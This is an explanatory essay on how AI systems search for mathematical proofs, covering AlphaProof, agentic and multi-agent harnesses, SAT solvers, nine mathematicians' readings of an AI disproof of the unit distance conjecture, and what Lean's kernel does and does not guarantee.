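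Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof chooses such tactics. A network with 3 billion adjustable numbers reads the current goals, suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Each round of the search then has three stages:

1. The software starts at the theorem and follows the highest-scoring tactic at each point until it reaches a state it hasn't explored.
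2. The network suggests tactics for that state. Lean runs them, and the software discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same result.
3. The network estimates how many steps the state still needs, and the software updates the estimates along the whole path.

In slightly simplified form, a tactic's score is Q + *c*P√N/(*m* + 1). P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, *m* is how many times the search has already followed it, and N is the sum of *m* over all tactics at that state. *c* controls how much the search explores. Q is γ to the power *s* − 1, where γ is a number below 1 and *s* is the estimated number of steps left, so shorter routes score higher.

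Suppose *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9. Tactic A seems to need 5 more steps, has a probability of 0.6, and has had 15 visits. Tactic B seems to need 8 more, has a probability of 0.4, and has had one visit. A scores 0.66 + 0.15 = 0.81 and B scores 0.48 + 0.80 = 1.28, so the search tries B. If B's estimate doesn't improve, the search returns to A after four more visits to B.

When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the proof needs all of them, so the search prioritises the part that looks hardest. For example, proving that *p* is prime is of little use if the proof that *p* is larger than *n* looks hopeless.

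### How training reduces the search

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still train on them by trying to prove or disprove each one. Only its successful attempts became training data. This loop took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is a Google chip for running neural networks).

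Most of the trial and error happened in training, and afterwards the network needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more rounds. Each round explores at most one new state, so this search is close in scale to that of de Groot's chess players.

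Further search helped, but slowly. The table shows the share of problems solved at different computing budgets.

| Average budget per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Multiplying the search by 360 added about 11 percentage points. For the extra training in the last two rows, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof practised on them. Hubert and colleagues cite Pólya as an inspiration, and the harness uses heuristics in his sense, but at a scale no mathematician could attempt.

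### The 2024 Olympiad and what has overtaken it

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, and it solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, a language model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. Generating many candidates is useful only if the system can eliminate the wrong ones.

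These results are now out of date. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. General-purpose models can also write the formal proofs. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six of the 2026 problems in Lean for about $8 each, without a tree search.

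### Repeating whole attempts

Repeated sampling is a simpler kind of search, in which the model attempts a whole proof many times and the harness keeps one that works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 500, this is about 99.3%.

The formula requires *p* to be the chance of success on the problem being attempted, which may be very different from the average on a benchmark. A model that averages 1% over a hundred problems might always solve one of them and never solve the other 99. In that case, 500 attempts at each problem would still solve only one. Attempts can also all fail for the same reason. Moalla and colleagues ran their system 16 times on an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 125 in a standard list,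 and every attempt ended with Lean running out of time.

The harness also has to identify which proofs are correct. At a 1% success rate, 500 attempts produce about 5 correct proofs and 495 failures. Lean can pick out the correct formal proofs, but a grader of prose proofs that wrongly accepted 5% of the failures would also pass about 25 incorrect ones.

### Leaving the search to the model

In h1, the system that Moalla and colleagues tested, the model edits a Lean file without a search tree or a prescribed plan. It receives the errors and remaining goals after every edit, and can look up known theorems. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof. If the proof fails, a model summarises what worked and what didn't, and the next round starts from the current file.

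This is still search, and successful attempts took as many as 1,123 rounds or 95 hours. Unlike in AlphaProof, the model decides which approach to try and when to abandon it. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 matched AlphaProof's score of 50 out of 100 on a set of research problems with known solutions, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem.

One of the team's experiments compares thinking with trial and error fairly directly. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort solved 89, at $20.63 each. At high effort, it reasoned longer before each trial and solved 99, at $5.34 each, with far fewer drafts for Lean to check.

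Longer attempts could also be better value than repeated ones. On five open Erdős problems, single attempts reached an average success rate of 82.5% for $138, including the cost of failures. Groups of three attempts cost $202 to reach at least that rate, although repetition did better at larger budgets. These figures exclude Problem 125, which h1 never solved. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system with a more elaborate built-in search, solved it.

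Built-in structure also helps in *LEVER* (2026), which breaks a theorem into parts and searches over the ways to combine them. With $3 per problem, it solved 96.3% of 80 Putnam problems. A competing agent that carried the full problem through every turn solved 80.0% and cost more. The comparison doesn't include h1, so it doesn't show whether such structure is worth adding to the best simple loop.

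### Passing failures to the next attempt

Repeated sampling discards what failed attempts discover. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for prose proofs that keeps these discoveries. Many copies of a model propose strategies, and other copies look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Further copies read small random batches of strategies with the criticisms of them, and write improved strategies. In one configuration, 32 strategies become 16, then 8, 5 and finally 1. If the final strategy is concrete enough, the harness divides the proof into sections and assigns them separately. If a reviewer later finds a fatal flaw in the strategy, the search for a strategy restarts, using the failed draft and the objections to it.

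Lin and colleagues ran this system on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's conjecture about the problem. The system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had no internet access. Over 15 rounds, it carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution.

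The researchers' largest trees for open problems started with slightly more than 100 strategies. Even if every round was that large, the whole run would have started from only about 1,500 strategies. Each strategy takes far more computation than one domino placement, but a search this small can succeed only if the model often proposes sensible ideas. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that merging can lose a good but unusual idea when most of the other strategies are variants of one approach.

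The rediscovery is weaker evidence than the original discovery. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and their account of the run doesn't quote the problem statement. A request for a construction with many unit distances would have revealed which side to argue. The researchers also describe the output as a draft that pursues the result, not as a verified proof.

Lin and colleagues also tested the harness on 300 theorems from computer science papers, using an automatic grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems alone and 54.0% with the harness, which used much more computation. Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 55.0% with the harness. At least one of the two harness runs succeeded on 77.3% of the theorems, close to the 79.3% (1 − 0.46 × 0.45) expected if their successes were independent. Each run failed on about half of the theorems that the other missed. A rule that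 chose between their proofs using a model's critiques got 71.0% right, so it sometimes passed over a correct proof.

### Code checks and human prompts

People can also direct the search. In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles, of any size, that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered. According to *Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), only 6 of about 600 contestants solved it, and public reports indicated that every AI system had failed.

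Wu and colleagues worked through the problem with GPT-5, which first answered 2*n* − 2 for an *n* × *n* grid. When a researcher told it to test small cases with code, it found that a 4 × 4 grid needs 5 tiles, not 6. Its next formula was (3*n* − 1)/2, rounded down. The table compares both formulas with the true minimum.

| | *n* = 4 | *n* = 8 | *n* = 9 | *n* = 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*n* − 2 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 4,048 |
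| (3*n* − 1)/2, rounded down | 5 | 11 | 13 | 3,037 |
| True minimum | 5 | 11 | 12 | 2,112 |

The second formula is right for grids from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 but fails at 9 × 9. Exhaustive search becomes infeasible by about 16 × 16, so it could not have supplied many more cases. A researcher pointed out that 2025 is 45² and suggested looking at perfect squares. GPT-5 then found the pattern *n* + 2√*n* − 3, which gives 2,112 for *n* = 2025.

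GPT-5 repeatedly failed to prove that fewer tiles would not suffice, so the researchers switched to Gemini 3 Pro. Its approach was to find *n* + 2√*n* − 3 squares, no two of which can share a tile. Most lie next to the uncovered squares. The rest come from the longest rising and longest falling sequences of uncovered squares. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that the product of these sequences' lengths is at least *n*, so their sum is at least 2√*n*.

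Code was less useful as a check on this proof. The construction worked for 98 of 100 random arrangements on a 10 × 10 grid, and the model declared it valid. But a lower bound has to hold for every arrangement, so the two failures meant that the construction or the code was wrong.

Wu and colleagues argue that generic prompts such as "verify with code" were enough, and that the models supplied the mathematics. Their appendix weakens this claim, because they acknowledge there that a person seems to have told Gemini directly to use this method of proof, and that some hints concerned the rising and falling sequences. The models did most of the work, but people made several of the choices that narrowed the search.

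### Searching every possibility

SAT solvers, like those used on the mutilated chessboard, are much closer to brute force. Marijn Heule, who worked on the chessboard proofs, also used SAT solvers on the Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether you can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the larger set, a number with more than 2,300 digits, so even a solver has to rule out huge groups of colourings at once. The mathematician Timothy Gowers called the result "the most disgusting proof ever", as Heule recalls in Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle*.

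As with the chessboard, a solver that finishes without finding a colouring has proved that none exists. A search guided by a learned model does not give this guarantee. If AlphaProof tries a thousand tactics without success, the statement may still have a proof that starts with a tactic the network never suggested. AlphaProof can therefore reject a statement only by proving its negation.

In return, a learned model can suggest options that nobody listed in advance. A SAT solver can only assign true or false to variables that someone has already chosen, and no finite set of those variables covers every definition that might help in a proof about primes. A network trained on mathematics can still suggest a useful one, such as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1.

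Even Heule's searches depended on human judgement. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians had spent years on the open problems he solved, and that he turned their insights into a form the solver could use. He said he "would have gotten nowhere" if he had started from scratch.

### What the 2026 results disclose

Some developers report how often their systems fail. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades old math problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (8.9%). h1 settled 8 of 236 statements listed as open (3.4%). Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model in a June 2026 test solved 6 of 10 fresh research questions.

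When few attempts succeed, the cost per problem understates the cost per proof. Aarhus University puts the typical cost of AlphaProof Nexus at a few hundred dollars per problem. If all 353 Erdős problems had cost $300 each to attempt, the total would have been almost $12,000 for each of the nine solved.

OpenAI has disclosed much larger totals for its September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The company used roughly 10,000 agents, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem over 88 hours, and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. These totals don't show how many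 separate approaches failed, because the number of tokens an agent uses on each approach can vary widely.

The agents may also have had a head start. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI had heard about his method for Navier–Stokes before its run. If the agents received any of that information, the totals understate the search needed to find the proof from scratch.

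Other developers disclose less. Moalla and colleagues list the cost of the company Axiom Math's perfect score on the 2026 IMO problems as "not reported", and Lin and colleagues don't give the total number of model calls behind their 15 rounds. The length of a proof doesn't show how much search produced it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, but a system could produce a proof that long by steadily pursuing one plan or after abandoning thousands of others.

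## The unit distance problem, as read by nine mathematicians

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Lin and colleagues later gave to their harness. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shortened proof, followed by a comment from each of its nine authors. Some of them also discuss the model's reasoning trace, so their comments are relevant to how the model found the argument.

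### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of *n* points with unit spacing has *n* − 1 such pairs. A 16 × 16 grid with the same spacing has 480 pairs among its 256 points, because most points have four neighbours at distance one.

Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, got more pairs by shrinking the grid. When the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point far from the edges then has 12 neighbours at distance one, and the 16 × 16 grid has 976 pairs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 neighbours, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But on a grid this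 small, more of those neighbours would lie beyond the edge, so the total falls to 912.

The number 65 works well because of its prime factors. Each grid point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to the number *a* + *b*i, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, called the Gaussian integers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying either factor of 5 by either factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives the 16 neighbours.

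Each additional prime of this kind (one more than a multiple of 4) doubles the number of neighbours but also increases the distance, so the grid has to be larger. Erdős balanced the two effects and got about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, but the best proven upper bound, from 1984, is of the order of *n* to the power 4/3.

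### Fixed primes in growing fields

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding roots such as i to the fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. With i alone, the degree is 2. Adding √3 raises it to 4, because a typical number is then *a* + *b*i + *c*√3 + *d*i√3. A prime can split further in a larger field. With √3, 13 also equals (4 + √3)(4 − √3), and in the combined field it splits into four factors, in two pairs.

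The model used fields of degree 2*f* in which each of *t* chosen primes splits into *f* pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᵗᶠ combinations. Erdős kept *f* at 1 and increased *t*, while the model kept the same primes and increased *f*.

Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives a rough calculation of why this helps. If the primes are all about as large as some number T, the arrangement needs about Tᵗᶠ points, and each point has about 2ᵗᶠ neighbours at the right distance. The number of neighbours is therefore about *n* to the power log 2/log T. Using more primes means using larger ones, so T rises and the exponent falls towards zero. Raising the degree does not change T, so with primes near 100 the exponent would stay at about 0.15 however large *n* became.

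That estimate ignores some losses. Factorisation is not unique in most larger fields, and only combinations in the same class yield the numbers the construction needs. OpenAI's paper on the proof, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, bounds the number of classes by Hᶠ, where H is a constant, which leaves at least (2ᵗ/H)ᶠ usable combinations. If H were 1,000 (an invented value), nine primes would be too few, because 512/1,000 is less than 1 and its powers shrink as *f* grows. Ten primes would give 1.024ᶠ, which is only about 1.27 when *f* is 10 but about 20 billion when *f* is 1,000.

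The fields therefore have to grow without H growing. Number theorists already knew how to build infinite towers of such fields, using a method named after Golod and Shafarevich. The numbers in each field form a regular grid in a space with *f* complex coordinates. The model's proof takes the grid points inside a window of fixed radius and projects them onto one coordinate, which is an ordinary plane. The steps that the combinations supply have length exactly 1 in every coordinate, so they keep that length after the projection. This gives at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs of points one unit apart, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*.

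### Why the first generalisation gives no encouragement

Replacing the Gaussian integers with another number field is a natural thing to try. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, explains in his comment that someone who tried it would probably have stopped, because they would have seen "no indication that the choice of field matters". The obvious version keeps Erdős's method and changes only the field, so the degree stays fixed while the number of primes grows. In any such field, about X/(2 log X) usable prime factors have size below X, so the trade-off between neighbours and points stays the same and the calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound. Fields of degree 4, 6 and 8 would all give the same answer, apart from small fluctuations that favour no particular field.

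At small sizes, an ordinary grid can have more unit distances than a construction like the model's. Understanding AI shows a pattern of 1,345 points, built in a similar way to the model's, that has 5,916 unit distances. A grid with 1,296 points has 7,632. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) later improved the construction to reach an exponent of 1.014. Going by the formulas alone, with Erdős's *c* at its limiting value of log 2, that exponent overtakes the grid only when *n* has about 10²¹ digits.

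A search that ranked approaches by their early improvements would therefore have discarded this one. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, came close to it when he tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He thought of letting the degree grow, but considered that a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. It also required many choices at once, including the size of the primes, the size of the window and how far the primes should split. Tao points out a gentler way, in which the degree and the number of primes grow together, as in a construction later found with Anthropic's Mythos model.

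### What the trace contains

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model with no harness to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Another AI had written the prompt, which ruled out partial results and called for either a proof or a disproof of the conjecture, without revealing which was right. An automatic grading system rated the answer very likely correct before anyone at OpenAI examined it.

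Arul Shankar found the trace "deeply interesting". By his account, the model went quickly through a vast array of ideas from many areas of mathematics and put most of its effort into looking for a counterexample. It reached the crucial idea in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", then worked towards the proof quite methodically. The model discarded many approaches in this heavily guided search, but it doesn't seem to have needed much trial and error once it had the right one.

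The trace also contains a reason for considering number fields. Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which the model reasons that extremal arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, possibly of enormous degree, and that the degree might be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance. It concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Pólya would have recognised this move, which turns an obstacle into something to exploit. As with any trace, the stated reason may not be what led the model to number fields.

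Shankar attributes the model's focus on counterexamples to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. These would look much the same in a single trace. A model that preferred constructions on every problem would also have spent most of its time here looking for a counterexample, and would have wasted that time if the conjecture had been true. Comparing the actual model's traces on true and false conjectures would help to distinguish good intuition from a predisposition towards constructions.

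Shankar also calls the result a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. He is judging the finished argument, so this is compatible with his description of a search that covered more ground than most people would attempt.

The length of the trace gives a rough idea of how much the model explored. OpenAI has published only an abridged version, which Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, puts at 120 pages. Rybin guesses that the full text was 20 times as long, and on that basis estimates that it had at most 1 to 2 million tokens and cost less than $100 to generate. Even if it were ten times longer than this estimate, the trace would be thousands of times shorter than the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents later wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem.

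### Patience, knowledge and the choice of problem

The nine mathematicians agree that the result is impressive, but they explain it differently. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, says a human discoverer would have had to meet four conditions: spend a long time on the conjecture, try seriously to disprove it despite Erdős's belief that it was true, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that suitable towers exist. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

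Tsimerman also stresses persistence, by which he means that a model may be able to keep working in a complicated setting, with many parameters and little intuition to rely on, "without getting overwhelmed". He adds that AI systems can't yet do this reliably. More people with more time could explore the paths Bloom has in mind, which people dismiss as not worth their time, but more time alone would not give a person the ability Tsimerman describes.

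Knowledge of the literature clearly mattered, because mathematicians had already used infinite towers of fields to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Those problems involve spaces of many dimensions, where a high-dimensional grid is a natural tool. The unit distance problem is about the flat plane, and Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree of the fields as a novel ingredient of the model's argument. Finding the proof therefore also required recognizing that the towers were relevant to a problem in the plane.

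Noga Alon gives more weight to the difficulty of the problem. He believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, and observes that the AI succeeded where many excellent researchers had failed. But Bloom thinks that people mostly tried to prove the conjecture, and Timothy Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Since the conjecture is false, it is unsurprising that it was hard to prove. The long history of failure is better evidence of that difficulty than of how hard it was to find a counterexample.

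Melanie Matchett Wood goes further, believing that if experts like the nine had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as long on it as they spent studying the AI's solution, they would have found one. But she also says that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her claim can't be tested now, and it assumes the group would have known to look for a counterexample rather than a proof, which is valuable information.

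Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, looks at how the model came to work on this problem. A mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. The best autonomous results from AI, he writes, have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This is a search over problems, one level above the search for a proof. It works well if the list includes a few problems that have stayed open because experts shared a mistaken belief or didn't know the relevant field. Litt suggests these two explanations for cases like this one.

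Wood warns that the published success leaves out the times AI systems claimed a proof and were wrong. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of problems in its collection or how many of the others the model solved. This one selected success shows that a general-purpose model can find an approach specialists missed and carry it through to a complete proof, but not how often that happens.

OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing. With the most computing, the internal model succeeded about half the time, according to Understanding AI. So the first success was not a rare fluke, at least with that much computing. But OpenAI chose the problem for retesting because the model had already solved it, so the rate is weak evidence about the rest of the list. Rybin estimates that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, solves about 0.4% of minor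 open problems in one attempt. He suspects the rate is low mostly because the model can solve only a small set of these problems, rather than because it has a small chance of solving each one. The retest is consistent with this explanation, though it covers one problem and a different model.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers first misunderstood the news and spent an evening thinking the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He says he isn't claiming that this is what happened.

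To make the comparison more precise, Gowers describes a measure of difficulty that he has discussed with colleagues at Cambridge. Suppose an expert could receive hints in a code of zeros and ones. The difficulty of a proof depends on the length *k* of the shortest sequence of hints that would let the expert reconstruct it. Since an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences, and would then need some time *t* to complete the proof, he suggests a difficulty of about 2ᵏ + *t*.

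The table applies this to an invented proof, with time in hours. The last column assumes the expert has to spend *t* hours on every possible sequence before rejecting it.

| Length of hint, *k* | Time with the hint, *t* | 2ᵏ + *t* | 2ᵏ × *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 bits | 500 | 1,524 | 512,000 |
| 20 bits | 10 | 1,048,586 | 10,485,760 |

The ten-bit hint is by far the best compromise under the simple formula, which gives a difficulty of 1,524. The longer hint makes the proof almost trivial, but finding that hint by brute force takes as long as working without one. The last column shows that most of the benefit disappears if bad hints take as long to rule out as good ones take to exploit. Gowers acknowledges that his formula leaves out the time needed to explore the possible hints and says that one could adjust for it.

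Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalise the best known construction. Both are heuristics in Pólya's sense. Sawin suggested a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors bounded in size. He thought this would help an expert make substantial progress, but probably wouldn't turn the rest into an exercise. The whole sequence of hints seems fairly short to Gowers. He suspects that Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem about distinct distances would need a much longer one, because it used several surprising ideas.

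The first hint could take a single bit, but how much information it gives depends on what the expert already believes. An expert who thinks the conjecture has a 1 in 16 chance of being false gains log₂ 16, or 4 bits, from learning that it is false. A solver who thinks true and false are equally likely gains only 1 bit. On this measure, the problem may have been easier for the model than for specialists who trusted Erdős. There is also some evidence that a short hint can help a lot. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint.

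Gowers uses his measure to sharpen the question about brute force. If models explore the space of hints much less efficiently than people do, they might find only proofs with short hint sequences, and that limit might persist. He saw no obvious sign of such inefficiency in the trace, but he adds that a lot of further thought might lie behind each written step. This is a serious possibility, given how much some models can calculate without writing anything down. His reading is also one expert's impression of one successful attempt. Measuring efficiency would require comparing how many unpromising ideas people and models pursue on the same problems, and for how long.

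Gowers thought that AI systems would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not easily dismiss, in hindsight, as easier than they had looked.

### One prime in place of many

The nine mathematicians' version of the proof is simpler than the model's. The model's proof needed many primes because it used each one only once, with two options for every pair of factors. The number of primes also had to be large enough for 2ᵗ to outweigh the losses from the field. The model achieved this by building its starting field from ℓ primes and then choosing other primes to split, with their number growing roughly as ℓ². The logarithm of the loss grows only about as fast as ℓ log ℓ, so the gain is eventually larger.

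After reading the proof, Sawin realised that a single prime is enough if the construction uses high powers of it. Call the two factors in a pair P and P′. Choosing one of them once gives two options, P or P′. Choosing twice gives three products, P², PP′ and P′², and choosing *k* times gives *k* + 1. The power can be as large as necessary without changing the field, so the loss from the field stays the same and doesn't have to be balanced against the number of options.

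Alon and colleagues carry this out with the prime 101 and a tower of fields built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Their *k* is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, which gives roughly as many options per pair as 59 primes used once each. The exponent is only about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page that tracks the known bounds, lists an unverified improvement to about 1.0358, which its author reached with help from ChatGPT.

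The mathematicians also replaced the model's tower, which grows by steps of degree 3, with one that grows by steps of degree 2 and needs slightly simpler notation. They found the model's choice puzzling, and the only explanation they found in the trace was a line about "nuisances" in degree-2 towers. The model's final answer adds that the construction needs fields that contain only real numbers before i is added. Steps of degree 3 keep the fields real automatically, while steps of degree 2 can introduce square roots of negative numbers unless the proof rules them out. The model seems to have chosen the version with fewer special cases to check.

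These changes make it easier to see which parts of the argument matter. They don't affect the correctness of the original proof, which Bloom describes as completely valid. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught mathematicians something new about the problem, because it shows that number theory is more useful in geometry than they suspected. A week later, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) used fields of growing degree to refute another conjecture, which gave a lower bound on how many different sums and products a set of numbers can have.

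The shorter version was also easier to check. Victor Wang notes that the complete argument takes only a few pages for a reader with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory, which made verification relatively smooth. He thinks the participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer.

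## What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Lean's kernel can check every step of a proof that is too long for people to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. Nobody could read and check it in full, as nine mathematicians could with the unit distance proof. The Lean community still certified it as correct the next day, because the kernel could check the steps and people had to check only the much shorter part that the kernel can't.

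### How the kernel checks a proof

A machine can check a proof if every step follows fixed rules. David Hilbert defined proof this way about a century ago, and *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition. Under it, a proof is a sequence of statements, each of which must be either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written strictly in this form.

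Lean does the same job with a different set of rules, known as type theory. Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. This example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, proves that if "p and q" is true, so is "q and p":

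```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

1. The first line names the theorem. It takes any two statements p and q, and a proof h of "p and q". The statement to prove, "q and p", comes after the last single colon.
2. `And.intro` is the rule that a proof of one statement and a proof of another make a proof of both together. Applying it splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and p.
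3. `h.right` is the second half of h, which proves q.
4. `h.left` is the first half, which proves p.

These tactics build what is essentially the expression `And.intro h.right h.left`. Since `h` proves "p and q", the kernel infers that `h.right` proves q, `h.left` proves p, and the whole expression proves "q and p". That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If `h.right` and `h.left` were swapped, the expression would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

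The kernel checks only the expression, not how a person or program produced it. Lean's automatic tactic `grind` can also prove this theorem, and a language model could write the expression directly, on its first attempt or its thousandth. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

In *We have proof automation now* (2026), Langley observes that once a statement is right, in theory it only matters that a proof exists. In practice, checking a complicated proof can use enormous amounts of memory.

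### The statement has to be the right one

Lean can check that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement someone intended to prove, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line version, which applies to all *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ with *n* at least 3, looks right but is false, because Lean's ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no valid proof of it can exist.

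The same slip does more harm when a theorem claims that something exists. Euler wrongly conjectured that three positive fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Suppose someone stated this result in Lean as the claim that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴ = *d*⁴ has a solution in ℕ. A model could prove it by setting all four numbers to 0. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, but the proof would not disprove Euler's conjecture.

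An expert can catch this by reading the statement and every definition it relies on. Trying to prove easy consequences that should hold, such as that *d* must be positive, also helps. Here the attempt would fail and reveal the mistake.

Long projects need another check, because a file can give a familiar name an unusual definition. An auditor writes the intended statement in a short separate file, leaving the proof blank. This file imports only Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A program called `comparator` tests whether the submitted theorem is exactly that statement, including the definitions behind it. It doesn't check whether the auditor's statement is right, so a person still has to read that file.

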